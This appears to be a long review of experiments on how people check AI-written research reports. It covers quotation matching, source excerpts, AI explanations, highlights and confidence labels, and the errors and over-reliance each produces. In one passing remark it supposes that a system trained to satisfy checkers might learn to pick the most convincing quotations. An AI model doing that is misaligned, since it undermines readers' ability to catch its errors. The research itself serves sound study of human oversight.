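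*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports the only one of the three experiments with planted errors. Its method, SymGen, applies the same principle to tables of data. When a model summarizes a basketball game, it writes a reference to a field in the table, such as the visiting team's points, instead of the number. Software then fills in the value. When readers move the cursor over the number, the interface shows the field's name and highlights the matching cell.

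The researchers took five correct summaries and made three faulty versions of each. In each faulty version, they changed one reference to point to another field whose value was within two units of the original, so the wrong number looked plausible. Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without, and each summary had a 50% chance of being faulty. The researchers timed each check until the person decided whether the summary matched the table.

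The average decision took 1.98 minutes with links and 2.50 minutes without them, a reduction of about 20 per cent. People were equally likely to identify errors in both conditions, but they reported slightly more confidence when they had links (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44).

This experiment is the best evidence that precise links can save time without letting more errors through, but it is fairly small. People saw roughly 60 faulty summaries in each condition, too few to rule out a fall of ten percentage points in the share of errors they caught. If half of the summaries were faulty, such a fall would let through five extra errors per 100 summaries. By Lijo's rule, the time saved would then be cancelled out if each missed error wasted about ten minutes (0.52 ÷ 0.05).

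The links were also well suited to exposing the seeded errors. In a practice example, a summary credited a player with 38 points, and the link showed that 38 was his team's three-point percentage. A link would help less if the number were right but the sentence around it were wrong, for example if it named the wrong winner. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference can be false. Prose reports may contain more of these errors than summaries of a table, because more of their meaning lies outside the numbers.

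### What a matching quotation leaves unchecked

All three experiments used old models. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their summaries, Slobodkin and colleagues used a Gemini model from 2023, and Worledge and colleagues used GPT-4 and the 2024 Gemini. The models' age probably affects the quality of the answers more than the time people need to compare a sentence with a passage. In a later experiment, *HoT* (2025), people also took nearly 25 per cent less time to check answers when facts were highlighted, but the experiment did not specifically test exact quotation.

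Newer models are good at copying, though this doesn't always make their claims easy to verify. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 synthetic clinical questions and sections from four medical guidelines. The models had to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. Software confirmed that the quotations were in the guidelines, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. The researchers did not time any readers.

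Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. They partly supported nearly all the rest. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 per cent. Some smaller models still had trouble copying quotations accurately, and only 69.0 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations passed the matching check.

Most of the missing support was in sections the models had already read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for new quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. This suggests having the model quote as it writes, then using software to look for the missing evidence. The extra quotations would give the reader more to read, which might reduce the time saved.

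Worledge and colleagues also found accurate quotations taken out of context. One answer quoted a web page as stating "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" in India. On the page, this was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that asked which were correct. Another answer, about batteries, quoted the sentence "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" meant ceramics, glass, batteries and several other products, but in the answer the phrase seemed to refer to a process for isolating the metal.

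Such cases were rare in that study. Only three of 1,383 citations in the quoted answers failed to support any part of their sentence, all because the quotation was out of context. But the source text for these answers came in snippets of about 1,000 characters, so a worker could not have noticed a qualification several pages away. The true rate for long documents could therefore be much higher.

String matching also doesn't show how the system chose its quotations. For the Google searches, Worledge and colleagues' software collected text from the top 50 results and kept the ten most relevant snippets. GPT-4 then chose quotations from those. Workers judged only the quotations they saw, and nobody measured what the system had left out. A system trained to satisfy checkers might learn to pick the most convincing quotations.

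The reader still has to check any inference the report draws from its quotations. This is easy in the film example, where the reader only has to compare two nationalities. It is much harder with the argument for dimming the ring road, because the conclusion appears in neither source, so the software has nothing to match.

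## Timed experiments on source excerpts, highlights and explanations

An AI system can put its own explanation beside a claim instead of a source excerpt. For the street-lamp claim, it might write: "The survey supports this claim, because the engineers recorded no increase in collisions after dimming." Unlike the paragraph from the survey, this explanation gives the reader a conclusion, but it leaves out village roads.

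Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared these aids in an experiment with 162 members of the public. The experiment used three short articles about threatened animals from *The Conversation*, a website that publishes academics' writing for general readers. An AI model had extracted five details from each article, such as the study's location and main finding, and each participant marked all 15 as correct or incorrect.

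The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers also told it to write plausible but incorrect ones. About 30 per cent of the answers people saw were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct answer was that leaving food out for predators had cut nest predation from 53 to 22 per cent, and the incorrect one was that doing so had raised breeding success by 35 per cent.

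One group of 54 people could open the whole article as a PDF. Another group saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw only an AI explanation.

| | Full PDF | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted (ideally 70%) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
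| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The estimates in the bottom two rows follow from the rows above them. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate, and rejecting it raises the accuracy rate, while a judgment about a right answer affects both rates equally. If 30 per cent of the answers are wrong, then

> share of wrong answers rejected = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

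For the explanation group this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40 per cent. Irons and colleagues' own tests confirm that this group caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because explanations made people better at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones. People with explanations missed about three times as many errors as people with paragraphs. They were just as confident in their judgments, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the PDF group).

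People who used the paragraphs, however, rejected about 16 per cent of the right answers, compared with 9 per cent with the PDF and 2 per cent with the explanations. If these rates held for the street-lamp report, which has 120 claims, six of them wrong, readers would save 15 minutes by using explanations instead of paragraphs but miss about 2.4 more errors. By Lijo's rule, explanations would then be worth having only if a missed error wasted less than about six minutes. But readers with paragraphs would also wrongly reject about 18 sound claims, compared with two for readers with explanations. If sorting out each of those took two minutes, explanations would be worth having as long as a missed error wasted less than about 20 minutes. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, because people may check differently when errors are rarer.

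### How far the CSIRO result extends

A fair checker would have given better explanations than the ones in this experiment. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they used the same small open-weights model, GPT-OSS 20B, to write both the answers and the explanations, and prompted it to justify each answer. It still explained why some of the wrong answers were wrong, which may account for many of the errors that participants caught. A stronger model instructed to look for mistakes would presumably mislead people less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how wrong explanations affect people than about how often explanations are wrong.

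The effect depended on the type of answer. For simple answers, such as the location of the study, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For answers that were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full PDF were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Compared with people who had the PDF, people with explanations accepted many more of these complex answers, and people with paragraphs accepted fewer. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who lack enough text to check an answer may prefer to reject it. They describe this whole analysis as exploratory, but it matters for research reports, which contain many summaries.

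The participants were not experts and had no stake in the results. Professionals who compile data might check more carefully and accept fewer explanations. The articles were also short, and someone who had read one to check the first answer could rely on memory for the other four. Finding a passage in a 90-page survey takes longer, so excerpts might save more time there than the 28 per cent they saved here, but they could also leave more out.

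The researchers left out articles for which a participant had mostly ignored the paragraphs or explanations, or had never opened the PDF. The error rates therefore describe people who looked at the evidence, and readers who don't look will presumably miss more.

### Passages and explanations in earlier experiments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with different material in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. Some people saw ten Wikipedia passages, averaging 188 words each, and others saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same passages. The verdicts in the explanations were right for 78 per cent of the claims.

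People took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations, with almost the same overall accuracy (73 and 74 per cent). But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were accurate 35 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who read passages and 49 per cent for people who saw only the claim. Many people wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

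Explanations cut the time by 60 per cent in this experiment and by 23 per cent in the CSIRO one, probably because ten passages are much more to read than three paragraphs. Explanations save less time when a system trims its excerpts well.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and source links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers tended to seem plausible.

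This table shows the share of correct judgments in both experiments. In the rows for Si and colleagues, "the AI" always means the ordinary one-sided explanation, even for people who did not see it.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues** | | |
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
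| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer alone | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 32% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI system, Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Links to whole pages, rather than to specific passages, made people more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. People spent about 58 seconds on a question when they saw the answer alone and 79 seconds when it came with links.

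People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, and with 83.3 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent. One of Theta's wrong answers, for example, was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Contradictions were also the main reason people rejected wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. In one case, ChatGPT labelled as false the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a Massachusetts town as his place of death and a New York cemetery as his burial place. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot.

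### Highlights

Highlights add no new text for the reader to check. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), a language model repeats the question, marks the key facts in it, and marks the same facts where they appear in its step-by-step answer. Software turns the marks into matching colors.

In one experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw them without. Highlights cut the average time from 62.38 seconds to 47.26. They raised accuracy on right answers from 78.82 to 84.48 per cent, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.21 to 54.83 per cent, only a little better than chance.

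Some of this gap may come from the scoring. When someone ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgment of "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would make them look better on wrong answers and worse on right ones, which is the pattern the researchers found. The true effect on over-reliance could be smaller than 17 percentage points.

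Two examples show how highlighting can mislead. In one, a passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker, and the question was how many he had kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two of them, missed the third and answered "two". A reader who looks only at the highlighted text will agree. In the other, a festival costs 420, a youth club covers a fifth of it and the organizer has 90. The model highlighted the relevant facts accurately but did not subtract the club's share, so it gave the shortfall as 330 instead of 246.

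The researchers argue that highlights still help overall because models are right more often than they are wrong. By their estimates, highlights improve a reader's total accuracy when the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, readers would judge 81.5 per cent of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2 per cent without.

Total accuracy is a poor measure of a checking aid when errors are rare. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct, someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90 per cent. Readers check a research report to find the few wrong claims, so the share of those they catch and the number of sound claims they reject matter more.

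### Fetching evidence and recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their result with earlier research on automation. People usually perform better when machines gather information for them, but when machines also recommend a decision, people engage less with the task and become worse at noticing errors. The three paragraphs only provided information, so participants still had to compare them with the answer. The explanation also included that comparison, so participants could finish the task by agreeing with it.

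The CSIRO experiment can't fully test this account because its explanation group received a verdict but also lost the source text, and either change could have made errors harder to catch. Si and colleagues separated these changes by giving some people both the passages and the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, these people were 43 per cent accurate, compared with 54 per cent for people with passages alone. They had the same evidence and took slightly longer (2.7 minutes per claim), so the verdict itself seems to have misled them. However, this is weak evidence because each group had only 16 people.

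Adding excerpts to an explanation may not undo the harm of a wrong verdict. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest this. When Theta was wrong, people who saw links agreed with it 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for people who saw links and an explanation. Adding the explanation removed most of the benefit of the links.

Giving people arguments for both sides of a claim helps when a one-sided explanation would have supported the wrong verdict, since neither argument settles the matter. ChatGPT wrote one explanation of why each claim was true and another of why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35 to 56 per cent on claims where one-sided explanations had misled people, but fell from 87 to 73 per cent on the others, because ChatGPT could argue persuasively for something false. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. The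 explanation against it correctly ranked him fifth, but the explanation in favor repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Overall, people given both explanations did no better than those who read only the passages.

Highlights contain no verdict, yet people who saw them accepted more wrong answers, so highlights fit the distinction less neatly. In the earlier experiment by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, by contrast, links from numbers to table cells had no measurable effect on how many errors people caught.

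The results may differ because some aids can reveal the model's error and others can't. If a model takes a number from the wrong cell, a link to that cell exposes the mistake, but a model that overlooks a field goal will also leave it out of its highlights. The CSIRO paragraphs could expose an error because a search formula selected them from the article by their wording, without input from the model that wrote the answer. Contradictions in an explanation may have helped because they also gave readers something to disagree with.

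The safest aids seem to be those that show text the AI did not write and let the reader compare it with the AI's claim. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing excerpts chosen by the answering model with excerpts from an independent search. The distinction also matters only when an automated checker's verdict is wrong. A checker that was nearly always right could save time and catch errors that people miss, and the remaining over-reliance would then do little harm.

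### What an excerpt can hide

An excerpt can mislead by leaving out evidence. Si and colleagues' ten passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5 per cent of the claims, and at least some of it for 93 per cent. When evidence was missing, people were less accurate, and the share of ChatGPT's explanations that were correct fell from 80.4 to 67.6 per cent because it relied on the same passages.

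Missing evidence is a particular problem for claims about totals and lists. One participant judged true a false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, after finding a couple of tours in the passages but no mention of eleven. The same difficulty may explain the weaker results for lists and summaries at CSIRO. Three paragraphs can confirm that an article mentions climate change and predators as threats to a bird, but they can't show that it mentions no other threats.

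The method of choosing an excerpt can also bias it towards the claim. CSIRO's search formula selected paragraphs that resembled the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. For the street-lamp claim, it would select paragraphs about dimming and collisions, and could easily miss the note about broken counters.

Letting readers open the full source from the excerpt could help, but Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that links alone achieve little, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, only 37.0 per cent of final answers were right if people had clicked a link, compared with 24.2 per cent if they had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused all of that difference. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of evidence together, but they did not test this, because each of their participants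 had only one kind.

A link might be more useful if it opened the source at the right place. The reading interface that Kambhamettu and colleagues call "attribution gradients" is built on this idea. It reveals the evidence in stages, so that the reader can stop at any point:

1. The reader clicks on a cited sentence, and the interface splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, colored bars show how many excerpts support it and how many contradict it. The excerpts come from every source cited in the answer, because the sources cited elsewhere often had relevant evidence too.
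3. The reader opens an excerpt, then the source itself as a PDF, which scrolls to the highlighted passage. An AI-written note explains how the passage relates to the claim.
4. If the passage cites another document for its evidence, the reader can open excerpts from that document as well.

If the street-lamp report cited a review article that cited the Ashdale survey, the reader could go from the claim to the review, and then to page 41 of the survey, without searching for either document.

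Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the interface with 15 graduate and medical students, most of whom had read many scientific papers. Each student spent ten minutes using it to review the evidence for one claim, and ten minutes reviewing another claim with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers. Both tools had the same sources. Afterwards, the students rewrote each claim to fit the evidence without looking at the sources, and a grader who did not know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims.

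The average grade was 4.00 with attribution gradients and 2.87 with the chatbot. Claims rewritten with the gradients were also more specific, more faithful to the evidence and more often correct. Of the eight rewritten claims that included both supporting and contradicting evidence, six came from students using the gradients. One student felt that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement", which fits the pattern in the other experiments.

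The students also recognized 51.3 per cent of a sample of evidence after using the gradients, compared with 17.3 per cent after using the chatbot. This comparison is less fair than the comparison of grades, because the researchers drew the sample from the evidence the gradients displayed.

Students opened source passages a median of 20 times with the gradients, and opened a median of two papers with the chatbot. That is much more than Kim and colleagues' participants did with plain links, probably in part because the students had a fixed amount of time to fill and a researcher watching over Zoom. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, where people thought aloud in front of a researcher, the click rate was 63.8 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent in the online experiment.

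Every task lasted ten minutes, so the study can't show whether the interface saves time. The researchers planted no errors, so the results are evidence of better understanding rather than better error detection. The interface combines fetching, by showing the source text, with recommending, by labeling each excerpt as supporting or contradicting. The researchers tested it only as a whole, so the results can't show whether the labels helped.

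Some of the labels were wrong, according to an outside reader who checked the 113 excerpts that the students could have seen. The reader agreed with every "contradicts" label, but the software had labelled only 73.5 per cent of the truly supporting excerpts as supporting. The labels that separated original evidence from evidence borrowed from another paper were less reliable. Only 36.4 per cent of the excerpts labelled as original support contained original data or results, and many of the rest were arguments or interpretation.

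The preparation was also slow and needed human supervision. GPT-5.1 extracted the claims and excerpts, but the researchers had to look up and download some of the further sources by hand, and still obtained only 74.5 per cent of the documents that the excerpts cited. They say that the software is too slow for existing answer engines. They deliberately processed everything before the sessions to find out how useful the design could be at its best. An automatic version would probably have more gaps and more wrong labels, and its readers might do less well.

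The interface can only show evidence from the sources an answer cites and the documents those sources cite. If the bar for contradicting evidence is empty, a reader could easily conclude that no such evidence exists.

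## Experiments on uncertainty labels

Source excerpts and links help a reader check a claim that the reader has already picked out. The purpose of an uncertainty label is to help with the picking. There are four kinds, and each would mark the street-lamp claim differently:

- Hedging words put the doubt into the sentence: "It's not clear, but dimming street lamps after midnight does not seem to increase road collisions."
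- Numerical confidence adds a figure, such as "Confidence: 60%".
- Colored spans mark the doubtful words, for example by shading "road collisions" red and the rest green.
- Provenance labels state where the text came from. Ai2 Asta, the research assistant that now includes Scholar QA, puts "LLM memory" on text that the model wrote without retrieved evidence.

The "LLM memory" label means that the reader has no source to compare a claim with, though the claim may still be true. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, gave Asta the same ten questions twice, four days apart. The label appeared almost entirely in the first set of reports, although Asta retrieved about as many passages each time. Asta may have relied less on the model's memory the second time, or it may have failed to label some of the text that came from memory.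 The study counted citations but did not check the claims, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found this less accurate than using the model's internal probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 100 per cent. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

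A third method is to generate the answer several times and measure how often the versions agree. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method and several others. If nine out of ten drafts of the street-lamp report stated that collisions did not rise, the confidence would be 90 per cent. This takes more computation, and if the agent misreads the survey in the same way every time, the drafts will still agree despite the error.

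A model can also give a word a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable in a computer program. Many names would work, so each has a low probability even though none is a mistake. A model might likewise split probability among "collisions", "crashes" and "accidents" without being uncertain about what the survey found.

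### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the claims it labels "90%" are correct. Suppose a system labels 50 claims "90%" and another 50 "60%". Of the first 50, 40 are right (80 per cent), and of the other 50, 30 are right (60 per cent). The system is overconfident by ten percentage points on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second. Expected calibration error, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues use, averages these gaps in proportion to the size of each group:

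> (50/100 × 10) + (50/100 × 0) = 5 percentage points

Now suppose the system labels all 100 claims "70%". Since 70 of them are right, its calibration error is zero, but the labels no longer help the reader decide which claims to check. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of confidence in long answers, warns that standard calibration scores can reward a model for always giving the average.

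Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The labels of 90 and 60 per cent score about 0.62, and the uniform label scores 0.5, the same as chance. Calibration matters when a reader is deciding whether to stop checking, but discrimination matters more when the reader is deciding what to check first, because a system whose figures are all 20 points too high still puts the claims in the right order.

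### Checking the flagged claims first

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and the system flags 20 claims as uncertain, including seven of the wrong ones. At 30 seconds a claim, checking the whole report takes 50 minutes. Checking only the flagged claims takes ten, so the labels save 40 minutes. But three errors get through, even if the reader catches every error among the flagged claims. (Twenty claims chosen at random would contain only two errors on average.)

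By Lijo's rule, skipping the unflagged claims is worthwhile if a missed error wastes less than about 13 minutes (40 ÷ 3). If it wastes more, the reader should check the other 80 claims too, and the labels save no time. If a missed error wastes ten hours, skipping the unflagged claims is worthwhile only when fewer than one in 1,200 of them is wrong, and in this example three in 80 are. The labels are most useful to a reader who has only ten minutes for checking, who finds seven errors with them instead of two.

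The flags in this example have a discrimination score of 0.78, which is realistic for short test questions. Steyvers and colleagues measured scores of about 0.75 for the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When people judged how likely each answer was to be right from the model's explanation alone, they scored only about 0.6. A reader who picked 20 claims from the report with that much skill would find roughly three or four of the ten errors. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from their explanations. This advantage might be smaller in a real report, because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely.

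### Effects on accuracy

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, though longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

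The researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate labels, they kept only the judgments in which the wording matched that confidence. In these cases, people were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than people who had read ordinary explanations. This only simulates accurate labeling, because no participant saw a full set of accurate labels or had time to learn how far to rely on them. The task also didn't involve checking sources, so it measured how people interpret labels, not how many errors the labels help them find.

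In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom later ran the Theta study, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Some people worked without AI. The others saw answers, with links, attributed to a fictional search engine. The answers came from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

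People who saw AI answers with first-person hedges answered 72.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent for people who saw the same answers without hedges. With impersonal hedges the figure was 67.9 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74.2 per cent, but the AI search engine the others used was unusually bad.

The next table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Kim and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

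| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| **AI that sometimes used first-person hedges** | | |
| Answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| **AI that sometimes used impersonal hedges** | | |
| Answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
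| Answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

On questions with two possible answers, people who saw no hedges accepted 67 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. People who saw first-person hedges still accepted 48 per cent. The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, and they seem to have worked by making people more careful. Hedges that appeared more often on wrong answers might help more, and would cause less needless doubt about right ones.

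The evidence on whether colored spans affect accuracy is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers correct three pieces of faulty code written by an AI model. Each programmer corrected one piece with no highlights, one with highlights on the tokens the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to change. The corrected code passed 38.3 per cent of the tests without highlights, 30.0 per cent with the low-probability highlights and 50.0 per cent with the highlights on likely changes. With so few programmers, these differences could be due to chance.

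### Effects on time

Kim and colleagues found that impersonal hedges led people to spend more time on hedged questions than on the rest, without significantly changing their average time per question. People who saw these hedges spent 2.23 minutes on questions with one and 1.84 minutes on the rest. Their overall average was 2.03 minutes, compared with 2.13 minutes for people who saw no hedges. First-person hedges had no significant effect on time, but people were more likely to report searching the internet after seeing one (34.1 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the unhedged answers).

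In the programming experiment, the effect of highlights on speed depended on which tokens they marked. Programmers took 8.61 minutes per task with highlights on tokens people were likely to change, 9.28 minutes with no highlights, and 9.58 minutes with highlights on low-probability tokens. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which probably made the differences smaller.

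In one task, the low-probability highlights marked the ordinary keyword that begins a function but missed a wrong function name and true-or-false values without their capital letters. The other highlights marked these mistakes because Vasconcelos and colleagues had already watched other programmers correct the same code and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. New reports come without such corrections, so the result is hard to apply to them and is better read as an estimate of how much very good labels could help. The equivalent for a research report would be a system trained on many readers' corrections that could predict errors in unchecked text.

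Mei and colleagues studied what readers need besides a label. They first asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed doubtful in AI-written biographies and explanations. People marked words, sentences and whole passages, but also relations between statements. One person noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Each sentence could seem fine alone, so labels on individual claims could miss the conflict.

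The researchers then built U-Lens, which groups and ranks doubtful passages, explains the concern and suggests what to do about it. In an experiment with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, U-Lens made checking more efficient than ordinary confidence cues did. People also divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. Everyone had some kind of label, so the comparison doesn't show whether confidence cues are better than no labels. It does suggest that much of the remaining effort comes after the reader notices the flag.

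### Effects on trust

A label can make people trust a system more without making them better at finding its errors. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company one answer about Beyoncé's films, next to the Wikipedia paragraph it came from. The researchers had written the answer, and about half of it was wrong. For example, it called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary and listed Beyoncé's own character as one of her co-stars.

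Participants saw the answer in several designs and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the AI and how easily they could judge the answer's accuracy. Without labels, trust averaged 2.63. Colors or scores showing which parts were accurate raised it to between 3.21 and 3.62. Three of the six designs also raised the ease rating, from 4.29 without labels to as high as 4.88. Marks linking the answer to the source raised trust too, but lowered the ease rating to 3.81. Everyone saw these marks last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Some participants found the designs distracting.

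The labels in this experiment were always right, because the researchers wrote them by hand. People had some reason to trust an AI that pointed out its own mistakes, but they might have trusted wrong labels just as much. Do and colleagues didn't measure how long people took to check or how many errors they caught, so the ratings for ease may not mean that people checked faster or better.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 5,151 people. Each person saw a chatbot's response about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either unlabelled or with one of several confidence or source labels. The labels had small effects on trust and on how accurate the response seemed, but these effects disappeared once the researchers told people whether the response was correct. Readers of a real report learn whether a claim is correct only by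 checking it, so a label's influence should last longest on claims they never check.

Hedging can also make people less willing to use a system. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate their willingness to use the search engine from 1 to 5. The average was 3.25 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges, which improved accuracy the most. Impersonal hedges did not lower the average. A company that wants people to keep using its product may therefore have a reason to choose the less effective wording.

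### Confidence in deep research agents

Most of these experiments used short texts, and several used old models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that newer models are still overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Labels based on the models' confidence would therefore make hard claims look safer than they are and easy claims look more doubtful. The labels could still rank the claims usefully, but they would understate the differences between them.

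*DualStake* (2026) reports that deep research agents are also usually overconfident unless developers train them specifically for calibration. The researchers modified an existing search agent to give its confidence after each retrieval as well as after the final answer. The retrieval figures were better calibrated than the final ones and were a stronger sign of uncertainty. An agent may be better at judging whether a page contains what it needs than at judging its own finished answer. If so, a report could label each claim with the confidence recorded when the agent found the evidence.

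Measuring calibration for a whole report is harder. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) points out that open-ended research questions have no definitive answers to compare the system's confidence against. It proposes an agent that estimates and adjusts its confidence as it writes. The lack of answers matters less if the label states only how likely the source is to support the claim. People can judge that by reading the source, as they did for the claims used to test DeepFact, and researchers could compare those judgments with the labels.

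### False reassurance and blanket hedging

Flagging some claims may make the others look safer than they are. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so she would not need to. In one of the programming tasks, the better highlights marked a single character, an unwanted zero. Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in one unusual case that neither the highlights nor the tests covered. The highlighted facts in the *HoT* experiment also gave readers false reassurance.

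The medical experiment provides some evidence against this worry. When an answer was wrong but had no hedge, people who sometimes saw impersonal hedges still answered the question correctly 32.8 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 33.0 per cent for people who never saw hedges. The figure was 43.6 per cent for people who saw first-person hedges, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. But these people saw a hedge on every second answer. If a report flagged only a few claims and the flags usually proved right, readers might be much less careful about the rest.

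If a system hedged everything to avoid false reassurance, its labels would save no time. In the example of 100 claims, the reader would again spend 50 minutes checking. Flagging 80 claims, including all ten wrong ones, would cut this to 40 minutes. Compared with flagging 20, the reader would spend 30 more minutes to find three more errors, which is worthwhile if each of those errors would have wasted more than ten minutes. Unnecessary hedges also lead people to reject sound claims. In the medical experiment, an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent.

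Developers have reasons both to include hedges and to limit them. Frequent hedges made people less willing to use the search engine, but Warren and colleagues' interviewees objected much more strongly to the idea of a confident wrong answer than to a hesitant right one.

### Fixed scales

Hedging words are also ambiguous. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80 per cent for "I'm pretty certain it's". The published rates for all the phrases tested are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could be partly chance. Still, a model that chooses between such phrases for style could change how many readers check a claim.

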